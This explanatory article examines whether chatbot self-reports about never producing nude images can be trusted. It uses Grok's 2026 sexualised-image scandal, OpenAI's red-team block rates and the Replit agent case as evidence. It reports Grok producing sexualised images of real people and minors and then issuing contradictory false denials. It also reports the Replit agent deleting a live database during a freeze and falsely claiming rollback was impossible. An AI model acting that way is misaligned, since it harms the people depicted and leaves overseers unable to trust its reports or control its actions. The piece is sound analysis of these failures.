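# Can an AI Chatbot Reliably Report That It Never Produces Nude Images?

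## How a chatbot that makes images works, and what Grok said about itself

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language, and many chatbots now also make pictures on request. When people ask what they will and won't make, chatbots often answer with some version of "I don't generate nude images." A chatbot's statement about its own abilities, rules, past outputs or likely behaviour is a self-report, and a self-report that it does not or never does something is a denial. A denial comes from the product itself, but whether it can reasonably be read as a product specification depends on how the product works internally.

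Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was an unusually public case around New Year 2026 because anyone could compare what it posted about itself with what it made. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) describes how users of the social network X can tag Grok's account in a post, and Grok's text and images then appear as posts on the network. In late December, X had introduced an "edit image" button. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported a large number of complaints that people were using the button to remove clothing from photographs of women and children. Users then began to question Grok about this.

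### What Grok posted, and what reporters found

The Daily Beast dates three statements Grok made about its own images to three consecutive days. On Wednesday 31 December, Grok posted an apology for having generated and shared, three days earlier, a sexualised image of two minors. (The copy in IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors* is dated 1 January, probably because of a time-zone difference.) On Thursday, a user asked whether Grok had generated such pictures. Its answer began "I've reviewed recent interactions" and conceded that there were "isolated cases". On Friday 2 January, Grok told another user, "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis or intimate scenarios", which contradicts both earlier statements.

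The apology means less than it seems to, because a user asked for it. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces the request, which was for "a heartfelt apology note". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one, in which Grok told its critics to "log off". Others had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of a *Star Wars* character. Grok did not always comply. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Belanger, 2026) describes how a well-known joker on X asked Grok to take the apology back and insult its critics, and Grok replied "my apology stands". Grok may have refused because of the insult, rather than because it was committed to the apology.

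On Friday, the day of the denial, Grok also posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was under way. An xAI employee had already written on X that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails, as Insurance Journal noted, so this self-report had some support from a person at the company. Belanger checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk and found no official acknowledgement. The first official response came on Saturday 3 January, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). By then, several newsrooms had reported Grok's posts as if they were official xAI statements.

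Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator, alleges in a lawsuit that she objected publicly when Grok altered a photograph of her, and that Grok then confirmed it would not do so again without her consent. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI* summarises the complaint, and TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* quotes the promise as covering "any future generations or responses". She alleges that many more altered images of her followed. This is one party's account, but the alleged promise is relevant because it concerns what Grok would do for other users in conversations that had not yet happened.

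Reporters' evidence about what Grok denied is a bit mixed. The Daily Beast looked through Grok's recently generated media and found no images of minors in bikinis, but it had seen screenshots of Grok complying with requests to undress a minor. Insurance Journal reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, some of which were later taken down. The denial was therefore false about the preceding days, even if a quick look at the newest images would not have shown this.

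The evidence was much clearer for adults. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), Reuters counted 102 public attempts by X users to have Grok put people in photographs into bikinis, all within ten minutes around midday on the day of the denial. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so these figures are minimums and don't give a reliable rate. Four days later, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok posted in under five minutes. Grok was posting millions of images at the time, according to a count by The New York Times (2026).

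None of this quite tests the claim "I never produce nude images". Grok's Friday denial was about children, not nudity in general, and WIRED noted that the images in its count did not contain nudity. DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* relays a Washington Post finding that Grok typically refused to make nudes but granted requests for revealing clothes. But xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" the summer before that permits partial adult nudity. The nonprofit AI Forensics also found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that Grok's own website and app would yield far more explicit images than Grok on X. A denial of nudity would therefore have been nearer the truth on X than on the website or app.

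### The path of one image request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a painting of a bather. It's an innocent request, but the result could be a nude. Several separate programs handle the request before a picture appears.

The operator, the company that runs the chatbot and sets its rules, writes instructions called a system prompt. Its software places these before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's view, and sends both to a language model, the program that writes the chatbot's text. A separate program, called a filter, may stop a request before the model answers or an output before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a component for such filters, a classifier that scores text and images for harmful content. The developer decides how to use the scores, for example to discard the item or send it to a reviewer.

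The language model may then write a refusal. Otherwise it typically writes a call to an image generator, which is a short piece of structured text with a description of the picture. That description may differ from the user's words. For example, "a painting of a bather" might reach the generator as a long paragraph about the light, the water and whether the bather is clothed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about a basic prompt, and can search the web, before producing the final image.

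The generator, which in Grok's case was a model called Aurora, turns the description into an image. Not every chatbot uses a separate generator. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into the language model itself, as its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains, though it still used filters around the model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes these safeguards. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card, for version 2.6.) Before a request goes to the generator, a language model checks it against policy and can refuse it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, inspects the text and any images that go into the generator and can stop the process there. It also inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. A block, in which a filter stops a request or an image, differs from a refusal, which the language model writes itself.

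The distinction matters for self-reports because a language model works only from its training and from what the operator's software puts into its input. In a typical design the model's view looks like this:

| Point on the path | What can happen | What reaches the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the user's message | Block before any answer | Nothing, or a notice if the operator sends one |
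| Language model's reply | Refusal, or a call to the generator | All of it |
| Filter on the generator's input | Block, no image | At most an error message |
| Generator | An image, milder or more explicit than the description | A confirmation, sometimes the image |
| Filter on the finished image | Block, image withheld | At most an error message |

The right-hand column varies from product to product, and operators seldom publish it. OpenAI's card describes the blocks but not what information the chat model receives about them.

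OpenAI (2025) measured how well the safeguards in its first built-in image generator worked with and without the chat model's refusals. It built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get past the safeguards by hand. With the filters alone, 95.5% of the test conversations ended without an image that broke the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that figure to 97.1%, but it also lowered the share of permissible requests that the system granted from 94.1% to 85.6%. In that product, then, the filters would have blocked most forbidden images even if the chat model had refused nothing.

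The newer card gives results for sexual content on two models. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and ran them through the whole system. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a harmless picture, and 0.52% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. For GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 1.04% produced such an image. A product with strict rules and several layers of filters can therefore still let through about one in 200, or one in 100, of the attempts in a hard test. These prompts are much harder than ordinary requests, and an image can break a sexual-content rule without showing a nude, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often users get nudes.

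Users can find it hard to tell a refusal from a block. In the Reuters count of 2 January, one user got an altered photograph, asked for a more revealing version, and apparently got no response. Reuters reporters later ran their own test, described in *Grok still produces sexualized images*, and could not always establish why Grok had declined. Some requests got no response or a generic error, and only seven got a message calling the request inappropriate. In *API Issue*, a developer on OpenAI's forum similarly complains that a request for several images can return fewer, with no reason given for the missing ones. That is one user's report, but it is consistent with a filter that checks each image separately.

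Operators also change these parts independently of one another. After the complaints, X first limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics had found people in minimal attire in about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year. By mid-January the share was below 10%. Such a change can be made without altering the language model. Operators can also loosen their policies. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, described the 2025 launch as a shift away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas. A chatbot's description of its own rules can therefore suddenly become outdated, whether the rules become stricter or more permissive.

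### Why the same request can get two answers

A language model does not look its reply up anywhere. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a number the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

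Suppose the reply to the earlier request for a bather could open with only two words, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Here" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the reply would open with "Sorry" about 73% of the time and "Here" about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split would be 88 to 12, and close to zero the word with the higher score would almost always win. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. Each later token depends on the text so far, so a reply that begins with "Sorry" will most likely become a refusal. A user who sends the same request in two fresh sessions, meaning new conversations that carry nothing over from earlier ones, may therefore get a refusal in the first and a picture in the second.

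Image generators add a draw of their own. They commonly start from random numbers, so one description yields a different picture each time, and a filter may pass the first picture and block the next. (The Reuters count is no demonstration of any of this, since the 102 requests differed in their wording and their photographs.)

A chatbot generates statements about itself by the same procedure. If asked twice whether it makes nude images, it may deny it once and hedge the second time. Chance alone could have produced some of Grok's contradictions, but its three statements also answered three differently worded messages. In *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, Orland (2026) points out that replies can change heavily with the phrasing of a question or with a new system prompt.

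The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then use example conversations and ratings of its replies to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse comes from this later stage, and so does much of the way it describes itself. A developer can reward the model for declining requests for nude images and, with other examples, for answering "no" when asked whether it makes them. The model's denials will often match its behavior because the same company wrote both sets of examples under the same policy, which is a reason to give a denial some weight. But the model learns the two from different examples, and ordinary training has no step that checks whether what it says about itself matches what it does. The filters, and the image generator if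 it is a separate model, are trained separately.

Grok's denial of 2 January was one sampled response from a language model to one user's message. The pictures reporters were counting that day came from thousands of other users running the whole chain of programs. What can anyone learn about the product from the denial?

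## What "I never produce nude images" claims

On the Friday of its denial, Grok also posted a longer answer about its rules. Asianet Newsable quotes it as saying that explicit content "like nudity or underwear" was "strictly prohibited" and that "My safeguards block such generations". Anyone can check the first claim by reading the operator's policy, but checking the second requires looking at the images Grok was making. The reporters who looked that day found images of people in bikinis.

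"I never produce nude images" is hard to check because "I", "never", "produce" and "nude" can each mean more than one thing.

### Four meanings of "never"

A chatbot's claim that it never produces nude images could mean that it cannot make one, would not make one if asked, is not allowed to, or has not made one so far. Someone who says "I never eat meat" is usually describing a habit, a rule and a personal history, which tend to go together in people but often don't in chatbots.

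"I cannot" is a claim about capability. It is true only if no input would make the product generate a nude image, so one such image refutes it, at least for the version that made the image. Failed attempts support it only weakly, since some untried wording might work. The product's design could support it better, for example if it had no image generator. Insiders' statements are relevant too. In July 2025 an xAI employee, Mati Roy, wrote that videos from the new Grok Imagine feature had a spicy mode that "can do nudity", according to Time (2025), citing NBC News. Roy's post seems to have been deleted, but if it was accurate, "I cannot" was already false for that part of Grok.

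"I would not" is a claim about disposition, which is what a system tends to do when asked. It is true if, over many requests, the share that end in a nude image is close to zero. That share depends heavily on the requests. It could be negligible for landscapes, higher for bathers and much higher when people are trying to get a nude. Testing the claim therefore requires a large number of recorded requests of a stated kind.

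"I am not allowed to" is a claim about policy, and it is true if the operator forbids such images. The evidence is in documents, mainly the operator's published rules and the system prompt, if the operator releases it. The images a chatbot produces have little bearing on the claim, because a chatbot can break its operator's rules. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that the images of minors Grok published around New Year apparently violated its operator's own policy.

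"I have not produced nude images" is a claim about the past. It is true if none of the images the product has ever made is a nude, and the best evidence is the operator's own logs. A published nude made by the product would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it, because many images never become public.

A product that cannot make nude images also would not make them, and it has not made any since it was built that way. The reverse doesn't follow, because a chatbot launched this morning with no rules might not have made any yet.

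A very low rate doesn't guarantee a clean history either. If each request independently has a probability p of ending in a nude image, the chance that n requests produce none is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

Suppose the probability p that a request produces a nude image is one in 100,000 (an invented figure). A newsroom that sends 10,000 requests then has about a 90% chance of seeing no nudes. Over five million requests, the chatbot would produce about 50 on average, and the chance of it producing none is practically zero. A chatbot with millions of users can therefore be very unlikely to produce a nude image on any one request and still have produced some.

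### Who "I" is, and what counts as producing

If a separate generator draws the pictures, the language model could truthfully write "I don't make images", but a user would reasonably think this applied to the whole product.

Even the product's name can be ambiguous. X's 14 January announcement about revealing clothing referred only to edits by "the Grok account". *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that free users could still use the editing tool the next morning through X's "Edit image" button and on Grok's own website and app. PBS NewsHour likewise reported that the new limits had not stopped the separate Grok Imagine app from generating explicit images. X's statement may have been accurate about the account, but that is only one of the places where people can use the chatbot, so a reader who took the statement to cover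 Grok in general would have been wrong.

The word "produce" is ambiguous even for a chatbot with no image generator, because the chatbot can still write code for a drawing. In SVG, for example, lines of text describe shapes and a web browser draws them. "I cannot produce images" is true if only the chatbot's direct output counts, since that is text, but false if producing an image includes supplying everything the browser needs to draw it. Users would probably count the drawing as the chatbot's work if the app displayed it immediately, and might be less sure if they had to paste the code into another program. A capability claim about a text-only model should therefore specify whether code counts.

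If the generator makes a nude image and a filter withholds it, "I have not produced a nude image" is false of the generator, but true of the product if "produce" means deliver to the user. A parent worried about what a child might see cares whether the image was delivered, while a woman whose photograph someone uploaded may also care that it was made at all.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a chatbot generated an image that it didn't show. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter from The Verge had Grok edit photographs of himself. Grok rarely resisted, but it sometimes returned a blurred-out image. This suggests that Grok generated those pictures and then hid them, although a blurred placeholder with no picture behind it might look the same.

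### What counts as nude

Technology companies have had to define nudity in order to moderate what their users post. Adobe has a short definition, which covers exposed genitals, an exposed anus, or a female breast with the nipple showing. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* is much longer and has a separate class called "near nudity". X gives only examples in its advertising policy, where genitalia, female breasts and buttocks illustrate "full and/or partial nudity". These rules govern what people may post or advertise, not what an image generator may make, but they give quite different results for the same picture:

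| Picture of an adult | Adobe | Meta | X, for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topless woman, nipples visible | Nude | Nude, with exceptions such as breastfeeding and protest | Full or partial nudity |
| Shirtless man | Not nude | Not nude | Not among the examples |
| Bare buttocks | Not nude | Nude in close-up | Full or partial nudity |
| Body visible through clothing | Not addressed | Near nudity in certain instances | Not addressed |
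| Bikini | Not nude | Not nude | Not among the examples |
| Photograph of a nude painting | Fine-art exception possible | Separate, looser rules | Not addressed |

Drawings need a separate rule. Meta counts digital imagery whether or not it looks photorealistic, so a computer-generated cartoon can be a nude. A photograph of an oil painting of the same scene comes under the rules for real-world art. A chatbot asked for "a classical painting of a bather" produces a digital image in the style of real-world art. Meta's wording probably makes this digital imagery, but a user who asked for a painting might well disagree.

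Whether toplessness counts as nudity matters for Grok in particular. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* summarises Gizmodo's finding that requests involving women in Grok Imagine's spicy mode frequently led to topless or fully nude pictures, even without explicit direction, while male celebrities at most lost their shirts. Adobe's definition counts the topless women as nude but not the shirtless men. A definition that ignored sex would have to either count all shirtless men as nude or exclude the topless women.

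The distinction between nudity and revealing clothing mattered most in January 2026. If Grok always refused nudes and granted only revealing clothes, as The Washington Post found it typically did, then "I never produce nude images" was true under Adobe's definition. But it didn't address the complaints of women who had been undressed down to a bikini. Image tools from Google and OpenAI could also edit people into bikinis, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The distinction also matters legally. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that the US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers "intimate" images, which people typically interpret as nude ones, and that the legal status of images that are only "undressed" is unsettled.

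See-through clothing falls between clothed and nude. Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 January Grok was still granting requests for transparent swimwear. In The Verge's later test, the reporter asked only for clothing, but Grok added genitals that were visible through mesh underwear. Most people would call that a nude or something very close to it. A chatbot could therefore refuse every request for nudes and still break the claim "I never produce nudes," which is about results rather than requests.

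### What the operator's rules allow

Of the four readings, "I am not allowed to" should be the easiest to check, because Grok's operator publishes its rules. The acceptable use policy that xAI (2025) put into effect on 2 January 2025 prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising or exploiting children, but it had no clause on nudity itself. A clause against "undressing or nudifying real persons" had been added by 12 July 2026, according to *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The clause is also in the policy that SpaceXSI (2026), as the operator now calls itself, put into effect on 14 August.

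Neither the 2025 policy nor the August 2026 one forbids nude images of imaginary adults. The social network X has also explicitly allowed labelled, consensual adult content since 2024, including "full or partial nudity" and AI-generated material, according to BetaNews' *Ex-Twitter X goes XXX with relaxation of adult content rules* (2024). So if a user had asked Grok about its published rules under either policy, "I am not allowed to produce nude images" would have been too broad. An accurate answer would have limited the restriction to images of real people and children.

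The policies also list what users must not do with the service, but they don't specify what Grok does when a user does it anyway. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) prohibits prompting an AI tool for intimate content of a real person without consent, "even if unsuccessful". xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) explains how to report such images, including generated ones, and promises to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both documents allow for the possibility that people will break the rule, and the second allows for some of them succeeding.

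The Tatva reports that in January 2026 Musk said Grok's NSFW ("not safe for work") setting was meant to allow limited nudity of imaginary adult characters, similar to what R-rated films show, with differences between countries. "I never produce nude images" is therefore false as a statement of policy for a user who has turned the setting on, though it could still be a fair description of what Grok tends to do for someone who has it off.

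The comparison with films is also vague. Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* notes that a film can get an R for its language, violence or drug use as well as for sexual scenes, so the rating doesn't specify which body parts may appear. Some of Grok Imagine's output fell outside Musk's description on any reading. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports WIRED's finding that public creations on the service included full nudity and sexualised depictions of celebrities, who are real people rather than imaginary ones.

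### Musk's denial of 14 January

On 14 January 2026, Musk wrote in a reply on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok ...", according to Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it*. This denial is much weaker than what Grok had posted twelve days earlier, although it sounds stronger.

"Not aware" makes the statement a claim about Musk's knowledge. It is true if he had not seen or heard of such an image, however many existed. TechRadar's *'It will refuse to produce anything illegal'* quotes him correctly, but states in a summary point that he insisted Grok "never created certain kinds of images", which is a claim about Grok's history that he did not make. The New York Times reported that he had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, so he knew about the editing feature.

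"Naked" excludes bikinis, underwear and probably see-through clothing. Grok's own denial had covered "bikinis or intimate scenarios". Its earlier apology was for a sexualised image, so Musk could concede everything in the apology without contradicting himself. "Underage" excludes all adults, including the women who said Grok had undressed them without their consent.

Musk's "literally zero" refers only to the images he was aware of, though it sounds like a total. Someone could say it after a thorough search that found nothing or without searching at all, and Musk didn't mention a search.

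Six days before Musk's post, Bloomberg Government's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that flags child abuse material, had found topless images of minors on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. The foundation said the material was unlike anything it had found from Grok on X. TechRadar is therefore not quite right to argue that Musk was answering a charge nobody had made, on the grounds that the complaints were about sexualised images of minors and not nude ones. Whether Musk's sentence denies the allegation depends on whether "naked" includes topless. The Record's *California AG to probe Musk's Grok for nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day Musk posted, citing reports of more serious material. Musk said only that he didn't know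 of such images, and his post gives no reason to think those reports were wrong.

Musk moves between the other readings in the rest of the post. He says Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", which is a claim about disposition, and that its "operating principle" is to obey local law, which is a claim about policy. He also says "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes do "something unexpected", which concedes that Grok can break the rule and that its refusals are not completely reliable.

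He also wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask. This is true, but users didn't necessarily ask for everything in the images. The Verge's reporter and Gizmodo both got nudity they hadn't requested.

The word "illegal" also makes the promise depend on where the user is. SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026), an AFP report, describes X's plan to block pictures of people in bikinis and underwear only where they are illegal, though it was not immediately clear where that was. The Associated Press could still generate images of people in bikinis from a free account in California. Musk's statement could therefore be true even if Grok refused a request in one country and granted the same request in another.

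### A version precise enough to test

A claim that someone could actually check would look more like this:

> In the first week of November 2026, the Grok phone app delivers a nude image in fewer than 1 in 1,000 fresh sessions. Each session consists of one plainly worded request for a nude picture of an imaginary adult, made in the United Kingdom on an adult's free account with the adult setting off. An image counts as nude if it shows exposed genitals, an exposed anus or a female nipple.

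The claim names the app because Grok's website and its account on X have behaved differently, and the country because the operator varies its rules by place. The adult setting is off because the operator permits some nudity when it is on. The claim uses the word "delivers" because a tester sees only what reaches the screen. The definition of nudity is close to Adobe's and lists body parts, so two people looking at the same picture should mostly agree. They would still need a rule for see-through clothing, such as counting a body part as exposed if it is clearly visible through the fabric.

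The rate of 1 in 1,000 is arbitrary, and a parent might want a stricter one. But testing the claim requires some rate, because no number of tests could confirm "never".

The kind of request matters most. Reuters' reporters chose not to request full nudity in their test of Grok, so their results can't settle this claim. Plain requests for nudes also wouldn't detect the unrequested nudity that The Verge and Gizmodo ran into. Grok could pass one test and fail the other, so unrequested nudity needs a second claim with the same app, dates and definition. For that claim, the tester would ask in each session for a picture of an imaginary adult in ordinary clothes.

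## Where a chatbot's statements about itself come from

If a user asked Grok whether it ever produces nude images, it would answer without running the sessions needed to test the claim. It would base its answer on its training, the information supplied by the operator's software, anything it looked up, and the wording of the question. Only some of this material is accurate, and a user who reads "I don't generate nude images" usually can't tell whether that statement came from the accurate part.

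### What the model learned in training

A language model's training text contains a lot of writing about chatbots, including news stories, company announcements, forum complaints and chatbot replies people posted online. If most of this writing describes chatbots that decline to make nudes, the model will tend to describe itself that way too. That description is false if the product differs from the chatbots people were writing about, as Grok did once it had a Spicy Mode.

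The training text also ends before the product launches, so it contains very little about the new model, though it may contain a lot about the previous version. If the previous version made no images and the new one does, the new one could easily deny that it makes them.

Developers partly correct for this by training the model on example answers about itself. These answers are a better source because people who know the product write them for that particular model. But those people write the answers before launch, and several products can use the same model. For example, Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to the system prompts in its Claude apps do not apply to its API, which other companies use to build on its models. One of those companies could connect Claude to an image generator with looser filters, and Claude might still describe itself as Anthropic trained it to.

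These example answers can also become outdated when the operator changes the filters without retraining the model. For someone relying on the answer, a learned denial that has become false is more harmful than a learned admission that no longer applies.

### What the operator puts in the system prompt

Operators can supply newer facts through the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, opens with a section on products that gives the model its own name and lists the other Claude models and apps. Anthropic then writes that "Claude's product knowledge ends here", warns that details may have changed, and tells Claude to answer questions about prices or message limits by saying it doesn't know and pointing to the support site. A chatbot that answered questions about nude images this way would be less reassuring than one that flatly denied making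 them, but it would make fewer false statements.

A statement that a chatbot repeats from its system prompt is true if the operator wrote it accurately and has kept it current. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list all its tools and got 23 names. This self-report is fairly safe because the model only had to copy text from its input. A separate image generator would typically be listed there too, so a chatbot's statement that it has one is among the better-founded things it can report about itself. Its statements about what the generator draws are less well founded, because a tool's description doesn't include its past output.

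Even a list of tools can be incomplete, and then the chatbot may deny something it can do. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Anthropic's April 2026 prompt introduced a way for Claude to search for tools not yet loaded, which it is supposed to use before saying it lacks a capability. Anthropic presumably added this because Claude was wrongly telling users it couldn't do things, or was likely to. The instruction applies to tools in general, but if the missing tool were an image generator, "I can't make images" would be false. For Claude, it would also be false if images include drawings made with code, since the September prompt has rules for such drawings and an example in which Claude makes a birthday banner.

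An operator can also deliberately make a chatbot's self-reports incomplete. When Claude declines a request on child safety grounds, Anthropic instructs it in its prompt to state the principle but leave out "which cues tripped" and "where the line sits", because those details would help people get around the rule. That seems sensible, but a user who asks why Claude refused will get only part of the reason.

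Reading the system prompt is therefore a useful but imperfect check on a denial. Anthropic publishes only one version of its prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. xAI also publishes prompts for Grok. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts. Other prompts are public only because users extracted them. One of these, leaked-system-prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), includes a statement that the model can edit images when a user instructs it to, and an instruction to ask for confirmation before generating one. If the text is genuine, Grok 3 could have truthfully reported both points by copying them.

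### What the model finds by searching

A chatbot that can search the web could find its operator's current policy and correct what it learned in training, but it could also find jokes. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from xAI explaining that Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When people asked "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. The Decoder (2025) reported that this happened especially on controversial subjects.

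xAI's fix was a new instruction for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. It told the model that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching in these cases. This keeps out the memes, but it also keeps out accurate news reports. If the instruction was still in force around New Year 2026, Grok would have been answering questions about its images without reading the coverage of them. That would help to explain a flat denial in the middle of a scandal, although xAI changes its prompts often and may have dropped the line by then.

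Search can also make a chatbot's self-reports less reliable by returning its own earlier posts. Several newsrooms had reported Grok's New Year apology as an official xAI statement. A later search could have returned those articles, and Grok could then have cited them as if they were independent confirmation.

### The user's wording, and plausible invention

The user's message is also part of the input, and it can supply most of the answer. Grok's apology was an extreme case because a user had asked for one. A question can also shape the answer less openly. In May 2025 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's unprompted posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit.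 Grok could have given this answer without any inside knowledge, because Caswell had asked for a suspect and Musk is the person mentioned most in writing about xAI.

Accurate information in a question helps the chatbot answer, for example if the user pastes in the operator's current rules and asks what they allow. A question that assumes something false can mislead it. "You never make nude images, do you?" encourages the chatbot to agree, and "Why did you make a nude picture of my neighbour?" encourages it to apologise, whether or not any such picture exists.

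Earlier messages can also affect what a chatbot says. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that an earlier turn in a conversation can change how often a model complies with the same text request. Anthropic also tells Claude in its prompt that users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier denial may have come from a different model and describe that model instead.

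If none of these sources contains the answer, the model will often invent one. It produces likely text, and a confident answer is often more likely than "I don't know" unless the developer has trained or instructed the model to give that response. Invented answers are often right because they are plausible. Someone who had never used many of these chatbots could reasonably guess that they don't generate nude images, but such a guess is weak evidence about any particular chatbot, even when the chatbot itself produces it.

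### What the model usually can't consult

A chatbot normally can't read the operator's logs, and its conversations leave no record in the language model. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, and a new session starts from the system prompt. Some products let the model search the same user's earlier chats. Claude has a setting for this, and two of the tools on Willison's list, "conversation_search" and "recent_chats", appear to be for that purpose. Searching those chats wouldn't help the model check a claim about what the product has made for other users.

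An operator could build a tool that lets the chatbot query the logs, and the chatbot's statements about past images could then be as reliable as the logs. The user would need to know that the chatbot had used the tool for a given answer.

On 1 January 2026, Grok stated that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and found "isolated cases". Readers can't tell from the wording whether it had reviewed anything. The statement could have been partly true. The extracted Grok 3 prompt lists searching X and analysing posts among the model's tools, so a later Grok may have been able to find and read some of its own public replies. Such a search would have missed private images made on the website or app, and any posts that had already disappeared. It could have shown that there were cases, but showing that they were "isolated" would have required a count of all the images. Grok may also have reviewed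 nothing. A customer-service employee would write "I've reviewed recent interactions" before conceding a mistake, so a language model is likely to produce that sentence too.

The model also tends to receive no information about what the filters do. In August 2026 Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test collections to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. An input classifier, a filter on incoming requests, blocked 794 of them, and the model refused another 790 in writing. By Jordan's estimate, about half of the requests that were blocked or refused never reached the model. These were text requests from collections that researchers had built to study refusals, so the split could be very different for requests for nude images.

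If Opus 5 could remember every one of its own refusals and a user asked how many of those prompts had been stopped, it would count only its refusals and answer 790, when the true number was 1,584. For the same reason, a chatbot would struggle to explain why its product rarely delivers nudes. It might credit its own refusals for what the filters mostly do, and it could not tell if the operator switched a filter off.

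Operators can pass some of this information to the model. In its September prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it may receive a reminder when a classifier fires, and one of the reminders is called "image_reminder". But the model receives a reminder only in a conversation it is still answering, and the reminder doesn't include a total for all users.

### Replit's agent and the database

Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state of a project, would not work. In posts reproduced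 by LatestLY, he wrote that it also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback did work.

The agent had falsely denied a publicly documented capability of its own product. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation at the time described rollback as discarding later changes, including "any database changes". Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

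Both explanations are plausible, and they can overlap. The documentation also described rollback as affecting the "development environment", but the lost data was in the production database, the one in live use. An agent that had learned this distinction might have concluded that rollback wouldn't help. Or it might have had no information about Replit's rollback and relied on general writing about databases, in which deleting a live one is often permanent. The conversation probably contributed too. The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and gave panic as one of its reasons, as a distraught employee might, and "it can't be undone" fits that account.

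Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's account of what it had done instead of relying on it. He could find out whether the rollback worked by trying it, but a user can't settle the claim "I never produce nude images" with a single attempt.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, has since announced automatic separation of development and production databases and improvements to rollback. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a checkpoint rollback for the development database and a separate way to restore the production database to a chosen point in time. An agent that had learned the 2025 documentation perfectly might therefore tell a user today that a single rollback covers everything. That answer would have been right for Lemkin, but it would now be wrong because the agent's information is old.

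### Grok's explanations of its own suspension

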